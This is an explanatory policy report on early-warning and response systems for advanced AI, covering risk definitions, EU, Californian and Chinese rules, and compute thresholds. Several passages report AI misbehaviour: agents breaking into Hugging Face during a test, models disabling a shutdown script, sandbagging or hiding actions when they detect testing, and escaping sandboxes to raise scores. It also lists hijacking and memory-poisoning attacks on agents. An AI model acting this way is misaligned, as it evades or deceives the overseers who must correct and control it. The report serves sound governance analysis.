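# Setting risk levels, dividing duties and building early warning for advanced AI

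## What an early-warning and response mechanism for AI is

An early-warning and response mechanism for artificial intelligence (AI) is a system through which a government and the companies that build and run AI decide which dangers matter, watch for signs of them, raise an alarm, act on it and learn from the result. Governments have long had such systems for floods, earthquakes and epidemics, but those for AI are new and mostly unfinished. They mainly cover general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse and plan across many fields, and agents, which are programs that use such a model to act on a computer with little human direction.

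AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international team of experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). An early-warning mechanism eases the dilemma because the government can decide on expensive measures in advance and apply them only when an agreed sign appears. Someone still has to choose a sign that appears before the damage is done.

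### Risk, hazard, incident and near miss

Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. The OECD's explainer *Name it to tame it* gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk of an explosion is greater if many people live nearby. The simplest way to combine severity and likelihood is to multiply them. A fault that occurs one year in ten and costs $10 million has an expected cost of $1 million a year, as does a disaster that occurs one year in ten thousand and costs $10 billion. A regulator should still treat them differently. The fault happens often enough that people can soon learn from past cases, and a company can insure against it. There are no past cases of the disaster to learn from until it happens, and the damage may then be irreparable.

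Safety engineers also distinguish a danger from the event it may cause. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies an engineering method of hazard analysis to AI, defines a hazard as a state or set of conditions that can lead to a loss. It defines an incident as an unplanned event that results in a loss, and a near miss as one that results in no loss but could have caused one under other conditions.

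In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) recounts a warning from the country's computer emergency team that the agent could misread an instruction and delete emails or core production data. In this example, the hazard is the agent's permission to delete. If the agent issues a delete command, the company has had a near miss if a backup restores every file and an incident if the files are lost.

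The OECD defines these terms a little differently. Its "AI incident" requires actual harm, and its "AI hazard" covers any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, so a near miss counts as a hazard. The boundary between an incident and a near miss is also not always clear. If the company's staff spend two days restoring the backup, for example, that time may or may not count as a loss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this boundary among the field's unsettled questions.

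Near misses matter because they offer lessons without the harm of a disaster, and they are more common than the disasters that share their causes. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites two industries that use them. International aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and the Basel II banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, also calls near misses a valuable source of learning. Yet Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI.

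### What "beyond human control" means

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. This excludes a stolen model that obeys a criminal, which is a case of misuse because someone still controls the model. It also excludes a program that misbehaves until its owner closes it, since the owner can easily regain control.

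Other definitions are less strict. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and sets no condition about the cost of recovery. On the loosest reading, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), even a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails is a loss-of-control event. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concludes that neither AI research nor other safety-critical industries support a common definition that people can act on. A regulator can still use the different definitions for different purposes. The strict one describes the outcome to prevent, but by the time events meet it, it is too late to intervene easily. The looser ones identify lesser failures to monitor as warnings. The Institute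 for Security and Technology, a US think tank, takes a similar approach, with warning levels from 0 to 5.

Three cases roughly show how severe a loss of control can be. In a mild case, an agent deletes files that its owner wanted to keep, and the owner stops it. In a more serious case, an agent has copied itself to rented servers in several countries and pays for them with money it earns online. Any operator could switch off any one copy, but finding them all might mean shutting down data centres on which banks and hospitals also depend, which would make recovery "extremely costly". In the worst case, no group of people can restore control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, an official guidance document, does not rule this out. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes its warning of AI that acquires resources, replicates itself and vies with humanity for control.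 *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its response scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery. Emergency planners can prepare for a costly recovery, but where recovery would be impossible, they can only try to prevent the loss of control.

All of these are active losses of control, in which a system does something to escape oversight. Bengio and colleagues distinguish them from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer exercise control themselves. No single event marks that change, so a mechanism triggered by alarms is poorly suited to it.

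Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that must hold together for the active kind. The system must be capable enough, for example at evading oversight and carrying out long plans. It must have a propensity to use its capabilities harmfully, either because someone directs it to or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. And its setting must give it the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are and what the AI can access and is permitted to do. In February 2026 they judged that current systems fell short because agents failed on longer tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. That assessment soon looked outdated. In July 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

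Some experts think this could plausibly lead to human extinction. Others think catastrophe is implausible, either because AI will never have the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The monitoring argument supports building a mechanism, since it holds only if somebody is watching and able to act. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy whose work Zhang and colleagues review, concluded that commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, then protection Y must be in place" let people prepare without first agreeing on whether the danger is near.

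### Where the idea came from

Most later schemes resemble a proposal from May 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that developers should test models for properties that could lead to disaster before one occurs. The group used "extreme" to mean, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind presented the work as an "early warning system for novel AI risks", according to the technology news site The Decoder.

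They asked for two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could cause extreme harm, for instance by attacking computer networks or helping to build a weapon. Alignment evaluations measure whether it tends to use such capabilities harmfully. As a rule of thumb, they treated a model as highly dangerous if it was capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it was misaligned. A model that behaves well in ordinary use can therefore still count as highly dangerous.

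Testing starts before the dangerous model exists, so the warning comes early. The developer tests weaker models, from previous training runs or from experiments leading up to the new run, and tries to forecast what the larger model will be able to do. During training, it repeats the tests regularly. If the results are worrying, it can study the cause, change the training method, train a smaller model, or delay or pause the run. Before release, it uses the results to decide whether to deploy the model and with what guardrails. It then widens access gradually and keeps monitoring, because users find applications that testers did not foresee. The developer reports to outsiders at each stage, and in a mature system an auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky training run.

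Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged several limits. Some capabilities emerge only at larger scale, so forecasts from small models miss them. Others go unnoticed in models already in use. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. A model might also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. This was mostly conjecture in 2023, but by 2026 Bengio and colleagues had reported that models regularly recognized test prompts as tests, and that in some experiments models scored lower when told that high scores would bring restrictions. A test that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it was, though bad results are still good evidence of danger.

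The 2023 proposal is useful on signals but has little on what a government does once harm is under way. China, by contrast, started with a large emergency apparatus but few indicators for AI. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, whose main contents appear in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, replaced a plan from 2005. Under the new plan, localities and departments are to monitor a long list of things, including "AI security", earthquakes, infectious diseases, food safety and financial anomalies.

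Zhang and colleagues take the entry as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The entry is thin evidence on its own, because the same list includes plant pests. The published text does not name AI in its definitions of the four types of emergency (natural disasters, accidents, public health events and social security events), and it assigns no agency to command the response to an AI emergency. A cyberattack by AI would presumably go to the central cyberspace office, which handles network security incidents, and an AI-designed pathogen to the National Health Commission. One instruction in the plan that does suit AI well is for officials to raise the level of response decisively for extreme events of low probability and high risk.

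Political backing came two months later, on 25 April 2025, when Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the leadership body of the Chinese Communist Party, that China must "construct systems for technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response", according to the official summary in Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Most of the speech concerned chips, software, talent and industrial growth. Xi was calling for systems that did not yet exist. In September 2026, the minister of state security was still asking for a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

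### Four phases of an emergency

China's revised Emergency Response Law, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), provides a useful outline, with a chapter on each of four phases. It took effect on 1 November 2024. A national standards committee has since adopted these phases in guidelines for generative AI services, and Zhang and colleagues match measures to each one.

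Prevention and preparedness covers plans, risk assessments, training and drills. In AI, for example, Anthropic switched on stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed a threshold in its safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on tests and precautions.

In the monitoring and early warning phase, authorities collect information and issue alerts. Alerts for foreseeable disasters have four colours, from blue to red. OpenAI similarly monitors how people use its models within its own services, and this continuous monitoring has helped it detect and stop automated scams, influence operations and malware campaigns.

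Response and rescue begins once the emergency has started and aims to contain it. Google did this on a small scale in February 2024, when it suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users found faults in the results.

Recovery and reconstruction includes learning from the event as well as repairing the damage. Article 92 of the law requires the government in charge to establish how the event unfolded and why, and to report the lessons to the level of government above it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that AI companies hold blameless postmortems, which look for failures without punishing the people involved, so that those closest to the event speak honestly. This is in tension with the national plan, which makes the findings on the most serious emergencies a basis for holding people responsible.

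Safety frameworks like those that grew out of the 2023 ideas fit the prevention and monitoring phases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this emphasis, comparing their interest to fire-resistant building codes more than to fire escapes. A government that adopts such frameworks still has to design most of the response itself.

### The chain of tasks, and who carries them out

For a regulator, the phases turn into a series of decisions:

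1. Decide which risks and which AI the rules cover.
2. Sort the AI into risk levels, with duties attached to each.
3. Set the thresholds between levels.
4. Divide the duties among the participants.
5. Choose indicators, the measurable signs that change before or as a risk grows, and watch them.
6. Decide which events people must report, to whom and how fast.
7. Settle who may order what when an alarm sounds.
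8. Test the arrangements and correct them.

Each task depends on the earlier ones. For example, an agent might start copying itself to outside servers. If the rules cover only products on sale and the agent runs inside its developer's laboratory, no one has a duty to watch it. If the rules cover the agent but set no threshold for self-copying, an engineer may see the copies and have no grounds for calling them an emergency. If a threshold exists but the cloud company that notices the traffic has no duty to report it, the authority does not find out. And if the report goes to an office without the power to order a shutdown, even an accurate warning does not stop the agent. Sidhu and colleagues make the same point about definitions, arguing that what counts as an incident affects what people go on to monitor, report, classify and investigate.

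Small weaknesses in each link compound. If eight links each work 95% of the time, independently, the whole chain works about 66% of the time (0.95 to the eighth power). If one link is missing, the chain fails however well the other seven work.

The work falls to six groups, and each has a different view of events.

| Participant | What it can observe | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, which builds a model or system and makes it available | Training, test results and use of the models it hosts | Delay training, restrict access or withdraw a model, unless anyone can already download it |
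| Deployer, which uses AI in its own work or services | What the system does in that setting | Cut the system's permissions or stop using it |
| Compute provider, which rents out chips and data centres | Unusual workloads, including possible rogue copies | Suspend access to hardware |
| Evaluator, which tests models, ideally from outside the developer | Capabilities and tendencies under test | Report results and advise against release |
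| User, who gives the system its instructions | Faults and harms in daily use | Complain, report or stop |
| Authority, such as a regulator or emergency agency | Whatever the others report, plus its own monitoring | Issue warnings and give orders within its legal powers |

Users matter more than their place in such a table suggests. A study of generative-AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. No participant sees the whole of an incident. When an agent rents servers under a false name, the developer may notice odd requests, the deployer a missing password and the compute provider a strange customer. Each can explain its own piece as a bug or ordinary fraud, and only someone who receives all three reports can see the pattern.

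## Deciding which risks and which AI are covered

Legislators begin by defining which harms count as risks, which models and developers the law covers, and whether its rules apply before a model goes on sale.

The most important laws here are the EU's AI Act and several US state laws. The EU's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois has since enacted its own law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records.

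### What the law counts as a risk

The EU regulates the most capable general-purpose models because of their "systemic risk". Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, this risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its effects must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, for example through the many companies that build products on one model. The definition doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

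California's term is "catastrophic risk", and its definition is much narrower. The bill analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) gives the wording. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also do at least one of these things in that incident:

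- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same term and figures. The version the legislature first passed used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 people.

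Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an incident with 40 dead and 15 badly hurt is large enough. An incident with 40 dead and nobody else hurt is large enough only if property damage exceeds $1 billion. The table applies the EU and California definitions to five invented cases, all involving a frontier model.

| Case | Systemic risk (EU) | Catastrophic risk (California) |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a pathogen that could kill thousands | Yes | Yes |
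| An agent acting alone steals $2 million from each of 1,000 firms | Probably | Only if the thefts count as one incident |
| A criminal steers a model through every step of a cyberattack that costs $2 billion | Probably | Probably not, because a person supervises the attack |
| Trading agents wipe $50 billion off share prices in an hour | Probably | No, because lost equity value does not count as property damage |
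| Over ten years, chatbots make millions of people less able to decide for themselves | Possibly | No, because there is no single incident |

The third case is the most surprising omission, because criminals who use AI as a tool are an obvious danger. California's cyberattack clause applies only where nobody meaningfully oversees the model, so it would exclude an attack that a criminal closely directs but cover the same attack if the criminal gave one instruction and left the model unsupervised.

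California also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and information publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. The last exclusion is sensible because a model that repeats a textbook adds little danger. It is harder to apply when a model combines facts from a hundred papers into one working procedure. The exclusion probably does not cover that procedure, because only the individual facts were public.

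The definitions differ most clearly on slow and diffuse harm. The EU's wording can include it, even the passive loss of control in which people gradually hand their decisions to AI, but in practice such harm is covered less fully. As Zhang and colleagues summarize it, the EU's code of practice, which developers may follow to show that they comply with the Act, names four risks for special attention: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must look for other systemic risks too, but a harm outside the four has no ready-made test or tier, and a busy compliance team will probably spend little time on it.

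Open wording lets a regulator respond to dangers that the drafters did not foresee, but it leads to disputes about whether a given risk is "significant". Fixed figures avoid those disputes but lead to others about where an incident ends. A legislature that prefers figures could partly address this by writing "a single incident or a series of connected incidents", which would cover a thousand connected thefts.

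### Which models and which companies

A law can define which AI it covers by the computing power used in training, the developer's size, the AI's demonstrated capabilities or its use. Most laws on frontier AI start with computing power, measured in arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold for a "frontier model" is ten times higher, at 10^26.

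A developer can estimate its position before training begins. The usual formula for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text from which it learns. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program corrects it, hence the six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

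6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

That is above the EU's threshold and below California's. With the same number of parameters, the developer could stay under the EU threshold by stopping training at about 8 trillion tokens, and would reach California's only at about 83 trillion. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones, so a very large model can still fall below the threshold.

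The EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. The European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Act presumes a high market impact once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. California has no comparable power to designate models. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but lawmakers replaced that power with an annual report of recommendations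 to the legislature.

California adds a revenue test. A developer above the compute threshold is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and report on the risks of internal use. Smaller developers that reach the compute threshold must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. The legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million in response to opposition to the bill.

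Revenue shows whether a company can afford compliance staff, but it is weak evidence of danger. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and almost no customers could train one of the strongest models and face only the lighter duties. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* addresses this by proposing that federal rules apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations if their developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

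David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 that a cutoff of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and favour rich laboratories. He put leading frontier models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His objection is serious for a rule based on compute alone, but much weaker for one that also requires large revenue or spending, because few small developers would meet both conditions.

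Rules can instead select AI by its use. The EU has a separate set of rules for AI in sensitive settings such as hiring, and China's 2023 measures require registration and a security assessment for public generative AI services that could shape opinion or mobilize people. Such rules work well for harms that depend on the setting, but they are poorly suited to an agent that breaks into computers, since its developer may have built it for another purpose.

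### Does training compute still find the dangerous models?

The case for using compute rests mostly on convenience, which matters a good deal to regulators. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, that outsiders can verify it, and that no other measure combines these features as well. The paper accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy and proposes it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve tests and further scrutiny. The test results, rather than the compute figure, would then determine the precautions.

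The correlation was strong when the EU drafted its Act. Pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, then made up 90–99% of total training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers have since relied more on later stages, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

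A fixed compute threshold can miss frontier models. The most direct evidence so far came in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed the growth in capability mainly to better algorithms, and noted that public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high. Those errors weaken the claim that training compute is easy to verify, at least for outsiders without access to a developer's records. An auditor with that access can check the total.

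The word "most" in the statement leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded 10^26. If one did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer in California. But it would have to publish a transparency report only for each new frontier *model*, so a Claude model below the line would not require one, however capable it was. Kaplan's figure is also only an upper bound, so it doesn't show whether any of these models fell below the EU's line.

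Later training does not explain the gap, because all three counts include it. California's covers the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, according to the statutory text in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model for a particular purpose. Anthropic's figure includes these later stages, according to a clarification on Twitter that backslashN cites. In the EU, Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble, includes "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" in the total. Under California's rule, the 1.8 × 10^25 model in the earlier example would become a frontier model if its developer used another 8.2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning.

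The EU and California may count the computation behind a distilled model differently. Suppose a developer trains a model of 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, all written by a much stronger model with a trillion active parameters. The training takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Writing the tokens took about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^25 in all. Under the recital, the EU count includes those operations, which puts the small model over the EU's threshold. California's text does not mention the generation of training data, so on a plain reading the model is far below California's threshold.

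A second gap opens when two companies work on the same model. For example, Company A trains an open-weight model, which anyone can download, with 6 × 10^25 operations, and Company B downloads it and adds 5 × 10^25. The total is above California's threshold, but neither company has used that much compute itself, and the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much on the model. Commission guidelines from July 2025 handle the case better because they treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification used more than a third of the original compute.

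Neither law counts the compute a model uses after training, while it works on a task. But *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, found that agents' measured capability changed when testers let them use more of this compute. A customer with a large budget may therefore get abilities from a model that its training compute does not indicate.

Two trends make a fixed compute threshold harder to keep. As hardware gets cheaper, more models cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI concluded that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell by two thirds each year, an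 ability that took 10^26 operations today would drop below the EU's threshold in a little over two years. Raising the threshold would reduce regulators' workload but leave more of these efficient models uncovered.

Capability tests avoid the problem by directly measuring what a model can do. They would cover an efficient but dangerous model and exempt a large but harmless one. But a regulator must first know which developers to test, and a developer cannot test a finished model until it has trained one. The results also depend on how much effort goes into testing, as the AISI work shows, so a developer that wants to avoid being covered by the law has a reason to test lightly.

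Chief scientists at the leading laboratories have also discussed pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as an option between compute and capability. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that laboratories base common limits partly on it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes Kaplan's reply, which gave data on the measure's weaknesses. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower on the index, at 137 against 149. The two companies use different data to measure loss, and the index scores come from different test settings, so small differences mean little. The figures are still a good reason not to base a law's scope on pretraining alone. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining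 would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring alignment problems.

Compute still works best for a regulator as a low initial threshold above which developers must notify the authority and run tests. Capability should then determine the heavier duties, and the regulator should be able to designate models that fall below the threshold. The EU's structure is close to this. California's is not yet, though its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions. The law directs the department to prefer simple criteria that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. These preferences all favour compute, so the department may be more inclined to adjust the compute threshold than to replace it.

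### Whether cover begins before release

The EU Act is in large part a product law, and most of its duties apply once a developer places a model on the market, meaning it first supplies the model in the EU in the course of business. Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service, but the Act still covers testing in real-world conditions. According to Recital 25, the exclusion is meant to support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research.

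There is a good case for exempting unreleased research models. Researchers train and discard many models, nearly all of them harmless, and having to assess each one would take time that might go to the few that matter. But this case depends on unreleased models affecting nobody outside the laboratory. Thieves can steal such a model, staff can give it wide access to the company's own systems, and an agent can leave its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

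MLex (2026) reported the resulting dispute in September. The Commission said that internal use of a model, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic had done, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He argued that the danger comes with a technology's availability rather than its public release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, argued that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent operates in the real world.

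The Act's preamble gives the Commission some support. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A recital guides the reading of a law but cannot override its articles, so a developer could still rely on the text of Article 2(8). It is also hard to see how a model used only in San Francisco has reached the EU market. However, Article 52 can apply before release, because it requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the criterion for high-impact capabilities.

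The California Legislature's *SB53* applies earlier. Its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and the compute they intend to use counts towards the threshold. Under the law, catastrophic risk can arise from a model's development, storage or use as well as its deployment. A large developer's safety framework must therefore cover internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The law keeps these summaries confidential.

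Suppose a large developer starts training a model in January, gives it to its own engineers in March and releases it in September. In California, the developer's framework applies from January, the state should receive a summary covering internal use by about June, and the developer publishes a transparency report in September. In the EU, on a narrow reading of the exemption, the developer might have few duties beyond notification until September, even if the model had been writing most of the company's code since spring.

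California's rules apply earlier, but they don't require outside scrutiny. The developer performs the assessment, writes the summary and sets the schedule. Before passing SB 53, the legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and removed internal-use assessments from what developers must publish. In August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Three months later, a report to the governor recommended mandatory independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to the summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

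A legislature could keep the research exemption for most laboratories and end it for any training run expected to cross the compute line. University groups and small companies would notice no change. The few developers above the line would have to notify the authority when the run begins and test the model before their own staff use it widely.

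## Sorting AI into risk levels

Most schemes sort AI into risk levels and attach heavier duties to the higher ones, so that a spam filter faces lighter rules than a model that could help design a pathogen. A regulator can sort by use, so the same software may be low-risk in a video game and high-risk in a courtroom. It can also sort by what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. The EU does both, in separate parts of one law. China's official guidance combines use and capability in a single grade, while AI companies sort mainly by capability.

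### Levels by use in the EU

The AI Act has four levels for AI systems, and a system's level depends mostly on the purpose its developer intends for it.

| Level | What puts a system there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Article 5 bans the practice | An employer's system that infers workers' emotions from their faces |
| High-risk | The system is, or protects the safety of, a product that needs an outside safety check, or Annex III lists its use | Software that ranks job applicants |
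| Transparency | People could mistake the system or its output for a person or a genuine recording | A customer-service chatbot |
| Minimal | Nothing above applies | A spam filter |

A system can belong to two levels at once. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and its developer must also make sure that applicants know they are talking to a machine.

A company finds its system's risk level under the EU AI Act by looking up the system's purpose in a list, without having to estimate how likely or severe a harm would be. Critics, including the legal scholar Martin Ebers, object that the Act is therefore not truly based on risk. Under this approach, a bakery that uses a program to rank twelve job applicants has a high-risk system. A bank that gives an AI agent administrator access to its computers, for maintenance only, probably has a minimal-risk system, even though a mistake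 by the agent could stop payments for a million customers.

The Act partly corrects for lists that are too broad. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting incoming documents. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so the bakery probably could not use it. Lists that are too narrow are harder to fix. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III within the eight areas already there, such as employment and law enforcement, but adding a new area requires new legislation.

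Fixed lists still have considerable advantages. A start-up can usually find its risk level within a few hours, without estimating the probability of a harm for which there are hardly any data. Two companies with the same product also get the same level, whereas letting each company assess its own risk would reward the less scrupulous one. But a fixed list is of little use for a general-purpose agent, because the user can give it a new purpose at any time.

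### China's combined grade

China's AI Safety Governance Framework sorts risks by origin, then grades them by seriousness. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published three versions, one each September since 2024.

Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework had two categories of risk. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, such as biased training data, and application risks come from how people use it, as with deepfakes. Version 2.0 added derivative risks, or wider effects on society and the environment such as job losses, as described in SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European project on Chinese standards. Version 1.0 had already mentioned the most extreme danger, an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework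 to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

The categories help a regulator decide where to intervene. Only the developer can fix an inherent flaw in a model, while a deployer can often remove an application risk by changing how it uses the system. Neither can do much alone about a derivative risk such as mass unemployment.

Version 2.0 also introduced the grading, which is based on the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of application. SESEC lists five resulting levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the system as "relatively high-level" and notes that the framework calls on each sector's regulators to adapt it.

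Those regulators will have to decide how to combine the factors, and their choice matters a great deal for loss of control. Suppose a regulator scores each factor from 1 to 5 for a powerful agent in its developer's own test environment. The scenario scores 1 because nobody relies on the agent, the scale scores 1 because it has no customers, and the level of intelligence scores 5. The average is 2.3, which would put the agent near "moderate". If the highest score sets the level, the agent is an "extremely serious" risk. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in roughly this position, so an average would have understated their risk. But using the highest score would also put a simple calculator app in the top level if enough people used it. A regulator could instead set a minimum level based on intelligence alone, and use the other two factors only to raise it.

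Version 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, keeps the three categories and the three grading factors. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by China's state television, describes this version as putting more weight on grading and on matching safety measures to risk levels.

Its clearest change concerns agents. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives them their own section under application risks, with four kinds of danger:

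- someone hijacks an agent's identity, or the agent has more permissions than it should;
- the agent misunderstands its task, or an attacker redirects its plan;
- an attacker tampers with the tools the agent calls;
- the agent's stored memory becomes distorted, or someone poisons or steals it.

A similar section covers robots and other AI with a physical body, and a new appendix covers risk management for agents. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says agents are treated separately because what they do online now affects the physical world.

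The framework has also become more concrete about loss of control. Version 2.0, as Sheehan and Singer describe it, emphasized principles and last resorts. Humans should keep the final decision, and operators should have "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Version 3.0 adds reported cases. In one, a model ordered to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and continued its task. In another, models deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done when they detected a test. The framework also describes models that broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores and entered real external systems. It names no company, but this case closely matches the Hugging Face breach.

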